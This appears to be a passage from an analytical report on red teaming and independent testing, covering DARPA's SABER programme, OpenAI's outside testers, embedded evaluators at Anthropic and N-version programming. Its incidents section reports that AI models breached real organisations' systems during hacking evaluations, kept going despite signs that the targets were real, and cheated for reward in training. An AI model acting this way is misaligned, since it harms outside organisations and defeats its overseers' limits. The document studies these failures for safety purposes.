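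The participants worked in three groups. The blue cell consisted of soldiers in squads of about five, led by a senior sergeant with many special operations deployments. The red cell had 8 to 15 people, usually the more experienced soldiers, led by a civilian with over thirty years in special operations and similar work. The white cell collected the data in pairs, each with one soldier and one engineer or scientist.

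The team first chose the technologies, then missions that suited them and enemy tactics to use against them. At the outpost's gate, for example, red cell members mixed with ordinary visitors and tried to bring in suspicious packages, which became harder to detect with each round. Developers had little time to train the blue cell, to reflect conditions in Afghanistan, where an arriving unit would have to learn the equipment quickly from the one it was replacing.

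If the patrol boat had gone through such a week, its builder would have had a morning to train a few sailors. People who knew how smugglers behave would then have tried to get past the boat several times a day, changing their approach as they learned.

### What the soldiers found

One developer brought a laser that detected chemicals at the gate. Its effective range was only half the safe distance from the explosive devices common in that combat area, so a bomb could have killed the operator even if the laser worked as designed. Discovering this required someone who knew the safe distance, but it didn't require defeating the laser.

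A device for tracking friendly troops shows the difference between technical and mission knowledge. Network specialists scanned its command server and found no exploitable weakness, though they did not try to overload it. But in use, the commander had to keep turning away from his main map to read the tracker on a separate screen. The developer later changed the message format so that troop positions appeared on the shared map.

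The best-documented repair was to a small generator that ran on several fuels. When its developer connected it to another company's battery kit, the white cell noticed that a soldier would have to watch the batteries and start the generator by hand. The developer added an automatic start, and the Marine Corps contracted to buy 3,000 of the improved generators. Connecting the two pieces of equipment revealed the problem, and the red cell seems to have played no part in finding it, although Klopfenstein presents this as a success for the red team.

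The team also scored each technology on logistics, technical performance and ease of use. Of 29 technologies at one event, soldiers seemed likely to accept seven, and eight appeared to need changes. The scores are a limited measure of resistance to an enemy, because only one of about fifteen items concerned digital security. However, the rating for observed performance was based partly on what happened against the red cell.

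The early events disappointed their sponsor, who thought the team imitated the enemy too weakly. In response, the team appointed a permanent red cell leader, brought in specialists in computer networks and electronic warfare (attacking or exploiting radio and other signals), and acquired jammers and replica weapons. Developers told Klopfenstein that the soldiers' scenarios were the most valuable part of the revised events, followed by the electronic and network tests.

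Klopfenstein co-wrote the team's reports, and he judged the new process largely from feedback and informal discussions. He did not compare its findings with those of an ordinary field trial without a red cell. Developers volunteered for the events and could decline the scenarios, so those whose technologies had the most serious weaknesses may have avoided the hardest tests. Some developers returned to check their repairs, which gave the team a form of retesting that many red teams lack.

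### Earlier attacks, and a story about Marines

In an interview with Warrior Maven, a military news site, Mary Miller, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, described a push to attack new designs well before production. Soldiers, engineers and acquisition staff had looked for gaps in the outposts' sensor coverage and for likely directions of attack. Miller said this had led to worthwhile design changes, and that the Army had applied the approach to a new programme.

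Attacking a design early makes repairs cheaper, but the weapon that reaches soldiers may differ considerably from the prototype. If the Navy tested an early patrol boat with one camera and bought a later version with two, the red team would have to repeat its attacks and look for weaknesses in how the boat combined the two images.

People often cite a story from defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) to show the value of such trials. DARPA had a robot that was supposed to detect people, and a group of Marines defeated it by moving and disguising themselves in ways its makers had not foreseen.

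If the story is accurate, it shows that a detector can work on the behaviour its makers expected and still fail against people who are trying to fool it. It doesn't show how often detectors fail this way, or whether more varied training data could have fixed the problem. It also doesn't show that the Marines' military knowledge mattered. Inventive people without military training might have done just as well, and the testers would have needed a second group of such people to find out.

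The Pentagon has since staged larger trials with robotic vehicles. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes one in South Australia in late 2023, where Australian scientists simulated attacks on American and British ground vehicles through electronic warfare, optical sensors and navigation signals. A Pentagon official called it rigorous red teaming, but Cooper reports no results.

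### SABER's plan for an AI red team

DARPA is trying to make field attacks on AI a repeatable part of testing through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme started from doubts about laboratory research. Researchers have shown many ways to deceive learned models, but according to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Laboratory attackers often control exactly what the model sees and can inspect its inner workings, while battlefield attackers first have to find a way to reach the model and must deal with changing light and a moving vehicle.

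DARPA's solicitation for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), divides the participants into three technical teams. In the first, several contractors develop attack techniques and one combines them into a toolkit. The second team supplies the vehicles and acts as the blue team. The third is a government team that plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effects. The first and third teams together form the AI red team.

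DARPA wants four kinds of attack skill. The last column gives examples of what each specialist would still need to ask the harbour patrol before attacking the patrol boat.

| Skill | What the attackers try to change | What they would need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The surroundings that the sensors observe | How close can a strange craft come before it matters? |
| Adversarial AI | The model's interpretation of what it receives | Which mistakes would make the sailor ashore ignore a craft? |
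| Cyber | The data, models and software behind the sensors | Who updates the boat, and how often? |
| Electronic warfare | The signals that reach the sensors | How much interference is normal in a busy port? |

SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model". SABER therefore covers the whole chain from the surroundings and sensors to the data used for retraining. But every attack has to work through the AI. Attackers may break into a computer to corrupt a vehicle's model, but not to take over the steering directly. The programme also excludes generative AI.

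The two exercises last nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make small rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting a week. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing techniques to set a baseline. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the exercises are meant to be more than one-off checks.

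### What SABER will measure

DARPA measures the red team's success with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

ARTE stands for AI Red Team Effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed to 80% of its usual speed has a P of 0.8. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The three θ values are weights that reflect what matters in the setting. A lower total in the brackets gives a higher score. DARPA expects the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

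Suppose performance has a weight of 0.5, and time and cost have weights of 0.25 each. If P is 0.8 for the first attack and T and C are both 0.5, the total is 0.65 and the score is about 1.54. If the red team later makes the same attack much quicker and cheaper, so that T and C both fall to 0.1, the total is 0.45 and the score is about 2.22. The score rises by 44%, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The formula is reasonable, because a cheap, quick attack is a greater danger than an expensive one. But readers of a future SABER report would need to see the three parts separately to know whether the vehicle had become easier to disrupt or the attackers had become more efficient.

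The choice of performance measure also depends on the mission. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA tells bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently, though it might experiment with groups. One bidder assumes in a question that the ground vehicle comes from DARPA's RACER programme. In a RACER demonstration described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, one vehicle scouted ahead while three waited behind it. Stopping the scout for five minutes might do more harm in that formation than slowing all four vehicles by a tenth, but an average speed would not show the difference in harm.

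SABER may help show how much a red team gains from access to the design, which the earlier cases left unclear. The attackers start without passwords or copies of the model. DARPA says it will then compare different levels of access, from white-box, where attackers can see inside the model, to black-box, where they see only its inputs and outputs, and "hidden-box", where they presumably see even less. The red team will learn from each experiment but will have no back-and-forth with the blue team while attacking. This separates the teams much more than in the helicopter programme, where the attackers attended design meetings.

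The comparison will be hard to interpret if the same people attack the same vehicle throughout. By the ninth month they will know the vehicle well, whatever documents DARPA withholds. DARPA could avoid this by giving a new group the restricted information late in the exercise, but this would cost more and require more people with the right skills and security clearances.

So far the public news about SABER concerns contracts, and no results from the exercises have been published. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of an award notice, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin on 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4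 million contract that includes developing physical attacks. If DARPA started its 24-month schedule in February, the first exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would follow in March.

The red team will share its feedback with the blue team, but making the vehicles more resistant to attack is outside SABER's scope. Even if SABER gets good results, someone else will have to pay for the fixes and check them.

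### Cyber red teams and AI red teams

SABER brings together specialists who have mostly worked apart. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025), a paper led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, compares 69 publications on cyber red teams with 99 on AI red teams. The cyber publications covered more stages of an attack, but none described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI publications described exploiting one, but none reported planning the engagement, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

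The contrast arises partly because researchers usually classify a publication about an attack on a learned model as AI red teaming. Some teams may also have planned their attacks carefully without describing the planning. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that many teams on each side leave out half of the system.

Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue mainly that real attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether that is an AI model or a password. Cyber teams also have decades of experience with rules of engagement, models of likely attackers, and procedures for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. Cyber teams adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, so perhaps they can also adapt to AI.

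A combined cyber and AI team would suit the patrol boat. A cyber team alone might get into the shore station but overlook the classifier, while an AI team alone might fool the classifier but never ask who can alter its training pictures. Together, they could test whether an intruder at the shore station could make the next version of the classifier ignore a certain kind of hull. SABER permits this kind of combined attack, but by the standard of Sinha and colleagues, its red team still does not fully imitate an enemy, because an enemy could take over the steering instead of attacking the AI. Leaving ordinary cyber attacks to the Pentagon's existing teams makes sense for research on AI, as long as those teams have time to test the same vehicle.

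Others think AI red teaming and cybersecurity red teaming should stay separate. They argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and that making AI red teams follow cybersecurity procedures could hold them back while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues describe and reject this position, but some of their observations partly support it. Learned models fail in ways people do not predict, sometimes only in rare situations, and the cause is often hard to find. Engineers can fix many software flaws with a small code change, but researchers have made little progress in stopping deceptive images after more than a decade of study.

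A learned system can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Fog or a new style of fishing boat might confuse the patrol boat's classifier. A cyber red team looks for what an opponent could do, so it has little reason to test for these failures. Testing for them requires people who can collect representative data, estimate error rates and tell a rare failure from a common one. The Pentagon's rules for AI testing already assign much of this work to ordinary operational testers.

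The two arguments are largely compatible. A combined red team is better at imitating an enemy, but the navy would still need separate tests for failures that no enemy causes. The danger in a merger is that a busy cyber team adds one AI specialist and its customers then assume it has covered every way the model can fail.

### What outsiders can learn and what they must borrow

Much of what a red team needs can be taught. Engineers can explain a vehicle's sensors and software, and attack specialists can turn part of their skill into tools for others to use, as SABER's toolkit contractor is supposed to do. At the Adaptive Red Team's events, the civilian who led the red cell taught enemy tactics to the soldiers assigned to it. Some knowledge of daily life can also be passed on quickly. A recently deployed soldier showed the developers pictures of a small outpost to help them understand, for example,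 that someone who dropped a screw there could not just fetch another.

A briefing is less useful when operators do not think to mention the important facts. Klopfenstein found that soldiers sometimes used equipment in ways its developers had not intended, and pushed it past limits that laboratory testers would have respected. The sailors who work with the patrol boat might silence an alarm that sounds whenever a ferry passes. They would probably not mention this in an interview, because to them it is routine. An outsider could discover it by spending several weeks in the control room, but a red team with only a week for the whole job would have to borrow someone who already works there.

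DARPA's SABER solicitation asks bidders to explain how their attacks would work in an operation. The qualities it lists for strong bids are technical and do not include experience serving alongside autonomous vehicles. The government team may include experts with that experience. If it does not, the people working on SABER could become very good at slowing vehicles without learning when a delay would matter to the soldiers waiting for them.

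Borrowed operators bring their own loyalties and habits. A petty officer on loan from the harbour patrol returns to a commander who may have spent three years asking for the boat being tested, so he may hesitate to expose its faults. Or he may fear that the boat will replace him and be too eager to see it fail. Even with no stake in the result, he shares his unit's habits. If smugglers have never come through the northern channel, he may advise the red team to ignore it, even though the team should test the assumption that they never will.

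The Adaptive Red Team's arrangement offers a partial solution. It kept a permanent leader for the red cell and borrowed soldiers from various organisations for each event, so no single unit supplied all the operational knowledge. The patrol boat's red team could borrow one sailor from this harbour and another from a port that isn't due to receive the boat. The second sailor would know less about the local tides but would find it easier to criticise the boat. A retired harbour policeman might be even better, since nobody in the programme could affect his career.

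The team should let these people suggest attacks and correct its mistakes about the harbour, but its permanent leader should decide what to test and should write the findings. Otherwise the commander could influence the report through the petty officer without asking to see it.

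## Outside testers at AI laboratories

Companies that build large AI models also need outside experts. A chemist can judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison would work, which most software engineers cannot. But unlike a military system built for a particular mission, a chatbot is used by millions of people for different purposes, so the company must first decide which uses to worry about.

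### How OpenAI runs an outside red team

OpenAI starts red teaming with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, to whom and by what means. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024) that employees usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen early results and know where the model is likely to have improved. Outside experts then add to the list or make it more specific. Priorities for the language model GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. OpenAI worried more about misleading and biased images when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3.

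The company then recruits people to match. They may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming. For example, scientists tested how well the o1 models could develop procedures for biological experiments.

OpenAI's four access levels differ mainly in how finished the model is. Testers may receive an early version without safeguards, a version with some safeguards, a nearly complete system before release, or the product the public already uses. Testing the early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the next round of training may make the findings obsolete. The public product has all its safeguards, but any fault testers find in it has already reached users. No level includes the training data or a place in design meetings, so these testers see much less than DARPA's helicopter red team did.

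Testers record each prompt and the model's answer, often with a category, a risk rating and their reasons for it. OpenAI can turn these records into automatic tests. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the red team's examples. A classifier then checked whether the system refused each forbidden request or rewrote it acceptably. If a red team found one paint scheme for the dinghy that fooled the navy's patrol boat, software could likewise generate 500 variations and try them on every new version of the boat's classifier. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they cover only the kinds of weakness that somebody has already found.

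In this arrangement OpenAI chooses the areas, the testers and the version of the model, and decides whether a finding breaks its policies. The testers use their own methods and judgement but have little managerial independence. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that early access can give red teamers an advantage in their own research or business. They treat this as unfair to competitors, but it could also make testers reluctant to annoy the company. Outside laboratories have more freedom in a separate arrangement, which OpenAI says it has used since GPT-4. They apply their own methods to early versions of a model.

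### What red teamers say about their employers

OpenAI's account describes how the process should work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Two of the interviews were pilots. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent red teaming firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience.

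The most common complaint was that red teaming came too late. Developers had often finished the software by then, so fixing a serious flaw was expensive. One team discovered that it could interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system. Managers first thought the team's invented disaster reports might be useful for publicity, but later ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," a tester on the team said. The blue team, which defended the system, could not repair the flaw because it was in the system's architecture.

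Other organisations did just enough to satisfy a regulator. A government project gave one outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and asked him to check whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because the regulator would go after the worst. Red teams also had little standing. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

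Red teamers who worked closely with developers sometimes tried a narrower range of attacks. One interviewee said that those who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in the training and missed less obvious approaches. This drawback of embedding red teamers with developers qualifies the case for giving a red team deep knowledge of the design.

Domain experts also had blind spots. Psychologists helped one company design a therapy chatbot, and their questionnaires were sound. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot asked the questions, and some became impatient with the length. The psychologists understood therapy but had little experience of how people behave with a chatbot. A retired harbour policeman could make a similar mistake about the patrol boat. He would know how smugglers react to a police launch, but smugglers might take more risks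 around a boat with nobody on board to recognise them.

Ren and colleagues found some interviewees through other interviewees and relied on their accounts of their own workplaces. The study shows that these obstacles exist, but it can't establish how common they are, especially outside China. It also excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories, because their work concerned faulty cloth rather than harm to users. It therefore provides less evidence about physical machines.

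### Tests that broke into real companies

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. Laboratories test how well agents can hack with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Because the agent being tested is the attacker, it may attack people who have nothing to do with the test if someone leaves the practice network connected to the internet.

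In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The exercises involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do.

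| Model | Harm outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Obtained a company's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and the model used one security company's stolen credentials to go further | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
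| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after a disclosure by OpenAI, and had identified all three cases by the next day. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

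A week later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta and OpenAI had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The laboratories blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. In a different incident, OpenAI's best known of the summer, its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

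On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the Institute's tests. A properly sealed network would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but the Institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so it needed a way to stop the model when it went beyond its assignment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's pause in outside cyber tests of unreleased models and its rules for resuming them. By default, the practice network must have no internet connection, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Testers must confirm that the exercise has a solution, since an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another. They should state the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims that may turn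 out to be false. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent exceeds those limits. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks actions exceeding the limits before they take effect, and moved high-risk exercises to stronger isolation.

### Who was checking the network

Hiring an outside firm gives a laboratory exercises that its own staff didn't design and results that they didn't produce, but it also divides responsibility for the test. Suppose the navy hired a contractor to run trials of the patrol boat in a part of the harbour that was meant to be closed. If the navy and the contractor each assumed that the other had told the ferry company, a ferry could end up in the boat's path even though the trial was independent.

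Anthropic's account fits this pattern. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, says that neither party knew about it, and admits that both could have examined the records more thoroughly. The timing fits too, because the fault went unnoticed for about three months but took only a day to find once someone looked. In April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, and about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

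Anthropic does not say which party had agreed to close the connection, so outsiders can't tell whether the contract was vague or one side failed to follow it. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation when it spoke to Axios for *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The cases at different laboratories may stem from one faulty arrangement at one contractor, which would make them weaker evidence about contractors in general.

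The disclosures show that two competent organisations can both fail to check a test environment, but they do not show that outside tests are more dangerous than internal ones. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but it did not publish separate totals for its own tests and Irregular's, so their incident rates cannot be compared. It later found misconfigurations in its internal environments too, although none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

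Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. By the end of August it blamed both. It suspected that the models had interpreted evidence to fit what they already believed, and said they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better coordination with Irregular would have contained this behaviour but not removed it.

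The new rules specify what the outside tester should check but do not require Anthropic to confirm the result before the first run, which leaves some of the original ambiguity in place. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, which could resolve this. A simple remedy would be to name one person at each organisation who must sign a statement that the network is sealed.

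### Evaluators with a desk and a laptop

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic's terms are the best known so far. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

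Anthropic is creating three tiers of access.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions and evaluators can challenge them publicly |
| Third | Almost what an employee can | Similar to the second tier |

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. CNA reports that in talks over access, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

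Outsiders had done some of this work before September. In February and March METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. In March a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

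Since the September promises, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities. This access is useful, but a three-week visit is much less than a permanent place in the company. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing with METR an outside review of the three incidents, but the list of METR's publications up to 5 November does not include one.

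The strongest reason for embedding evaluators is that outsiders cannot see some causes of failure. In August Anthropic suggested that the incidents might partly reflect flaws in training, where models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. During a freeze on changes that began in April, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems that included cheating and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. An outsider who sees only the finished model can watch it cheat, but an evaluator inside the company could also read the warnings and ask the reviewers why they dismissed them.

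Evaluators with inside access can still look in the wrong place. METR's March exercise tested internal monitoring, and a few weeks later the trouble began in a contractor's environment. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He would still rather have the arrangement than not.

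### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic calls the consultancy Accenture its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could therefore lose other business with Anthropic as well as the evaluation contract. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses.

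Some evaluators have rules to limit such pressure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, refuses funding that depends on its results and keeps control of the analysis in its public reports. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but as a first-tier evaluator it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic can keep its conclusions private despite these rules.

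METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still depends on the laboratories for access. Six people who share an office with Anthropic's risk team may also come to see problems as that team does, even if nobody pressures them. METR's right to challenge redactions in public offers some protection, because Anthropic would find it hard to end the arrangement quietly after a dispute.

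Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Bank examiners also have legal authority. METR's reported rights cover what it may see and publish, with no mention of a power to delay a release or order a repair. The Defense Science Board thought the submarine programme's senior sponsor needed that kind of power.

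In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and to make sure the evaluators have money and access. A government could go further by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all the laboratories, so that they would have less to lose by criticising a company whose office they were using.

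## Whether separate testers miss the same faults

A government that chose the evaluators could send two teams to each laboratory and expect the second to catch what the first missed. The navy could do the same with its patrol boat. If each team misses half the weaknesses, together they miss a quarter only if their misses are independent, meaning that the second team is equally likely to miss a weakness whether or not the first team missed it. Much of the evidence on whether misses are independent comes from programming, where engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately.

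### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, a computer runs several separately written versions of a program and takes the majority's answer. The method relies on the programmers' mistakes being unrelated, so that two versions will seldom be wrong about the same input. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption in 1984. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests.

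Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and checked the answers against another version that had been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 inputs would have caused two or more to fail.

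Collusion is an unlikely explanation, because all the common faults identified in the first analysis involved versions from both universities. One of these faults concerned a test of whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either zero or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did.

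### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that students working without proper discipline had written a small program and tested it too little, and that UCLA's own, more rigorous experiments had given different results.

Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. Their programs averaged 554 lines and the one UCLA program they used for comparison had 1,288, but both are tiny by industrial standards. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and told programmers which algorithms to use, leaving them less room to differ. The strongest reply was that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. It had counted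 identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 versions and failures were again not independent. Knight helped write the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, so it is not a fully separate confirmation. But one of the critics, John Kelly, also helped write it, which makes it hard to dismiss as the work of one side.

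The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The objection about students is harder to settle, because all the university experiments relied on them. Safety engineers were still arguing about it in June 2026, when Jones (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, compared it to the complaint that too many psychology studies use only American undergraduates. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one program they studied.

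They also never claimed that extra versions were useless. According to figures in their reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) add in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a customer who bought one particular group could not count on the average benefit.

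Red teams may miss the same faults as the programmers whose work they test. The reply cites Shimeall and Leveson's finding that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that if programmers tend to make a certain mistake, the people who design the tests may well make it too. A red team recruited from the same profession as the builders could have this problem even if the two groups have never met.

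### Why similar teams overlap

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains mathematically why separately written programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programmers who never communicate still tend to make mistakes on the same ones. By the same reasoning, separate teams looking for faults will tend to miss the same ones.

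Let θ be the probability that a team of a certain kind misses a particular fault. It is low for an obvious fault and high for an obscure one. If two teams of that kind search separately, the probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average miss rate and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the miss rate differs from fault to fault. The first term, the average squared, is the estimate people get by assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, so that estimate is too optimistic unless every fault is equally hard to find.

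Suppose the patrol boat has 100 faults. A typical cyber red team misses each of 50 easy ones 10% of the time and each of 50 hard ones 90% of the time, so its average miss rate is 50%. If all the faults were equally hard to find, two such teams working separately would both miss 25% of them on average. The variance in miss rates between faults adds 0.16, which raises this to 41%. The first team's misses are mostly hard faults, which a second team of the same kind will probably miss too.

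Adding more teams of the same kind reduces the share of missed faults slowly. Three teams would together miss about 36% of the faults and ten would miss 17%, but ten would miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in a hypothetical example of voting programs, each of which failed on two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Seventeen were needed when difficulty varied across inputs in a way Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible.

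### Two kinds of independence

Littlewood and colleagues point out in their 2001 review that early advocates of N-version programming mostly used "independent" to mean that the teams did not talk to each other. They hoped that statistical independence would follow. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that it does not, even when the teams are perfectly separated. In the model, the teams' results are independent for any given fault, but they are correlated overall because nobody knows beforehand which faults are hard.

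A reporting line and budget outside the programme also give a red team organisational independence. This prevents a manager from cutting the night trials or softening the report, but it doesn't change what the team finds difficult. Suppose the Army and the Air Force each lend the navy a certified cyber red team. The teams have different commanders and budgets, and neither sees the other's notes. If both trained on similar courses and prefer stolen passwords to software flaws, both may take over the shore station and never think of faking the navigation beacon, leaving the same omission in both reports.

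Strict separation can also remove useful knowledge. According to the same review, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Majority voting between separately written programs can't correct such a mistake if all the teams worked from the same wrong requirements. Similarly, a red team that accepts the navy's description of the harbour can miss errors in that description.

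A second team that reads the first team's notes is less independent, but it can search elsewhere. The two may then overlap less than teams that never communicate. But the second team may also adopt the first team's assumptions about the boat, so the navy might have it work alone for a week before it sees the notes.

### Teams that search differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own miss rate for each fault, θA for the first and θB for the second:

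P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if both methods tend to miss the same faults. It is negative if the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and a fault is then less likely to escape both teams than if they missed faults independently.

Suppose the navy replaces its second cyber team with radio engineers and a harbour pilot, who find the first team's hard faults easy and its easy faults hard. The new team also misses half the faults on average, so on its own it is no better than the team it replaced. But every fault is now easy for one of the two teams, so the chance that both miss it is only 10% × 90%, or 9%. The navy would need seventeen cyber teams of the original kind to miss as few faults.

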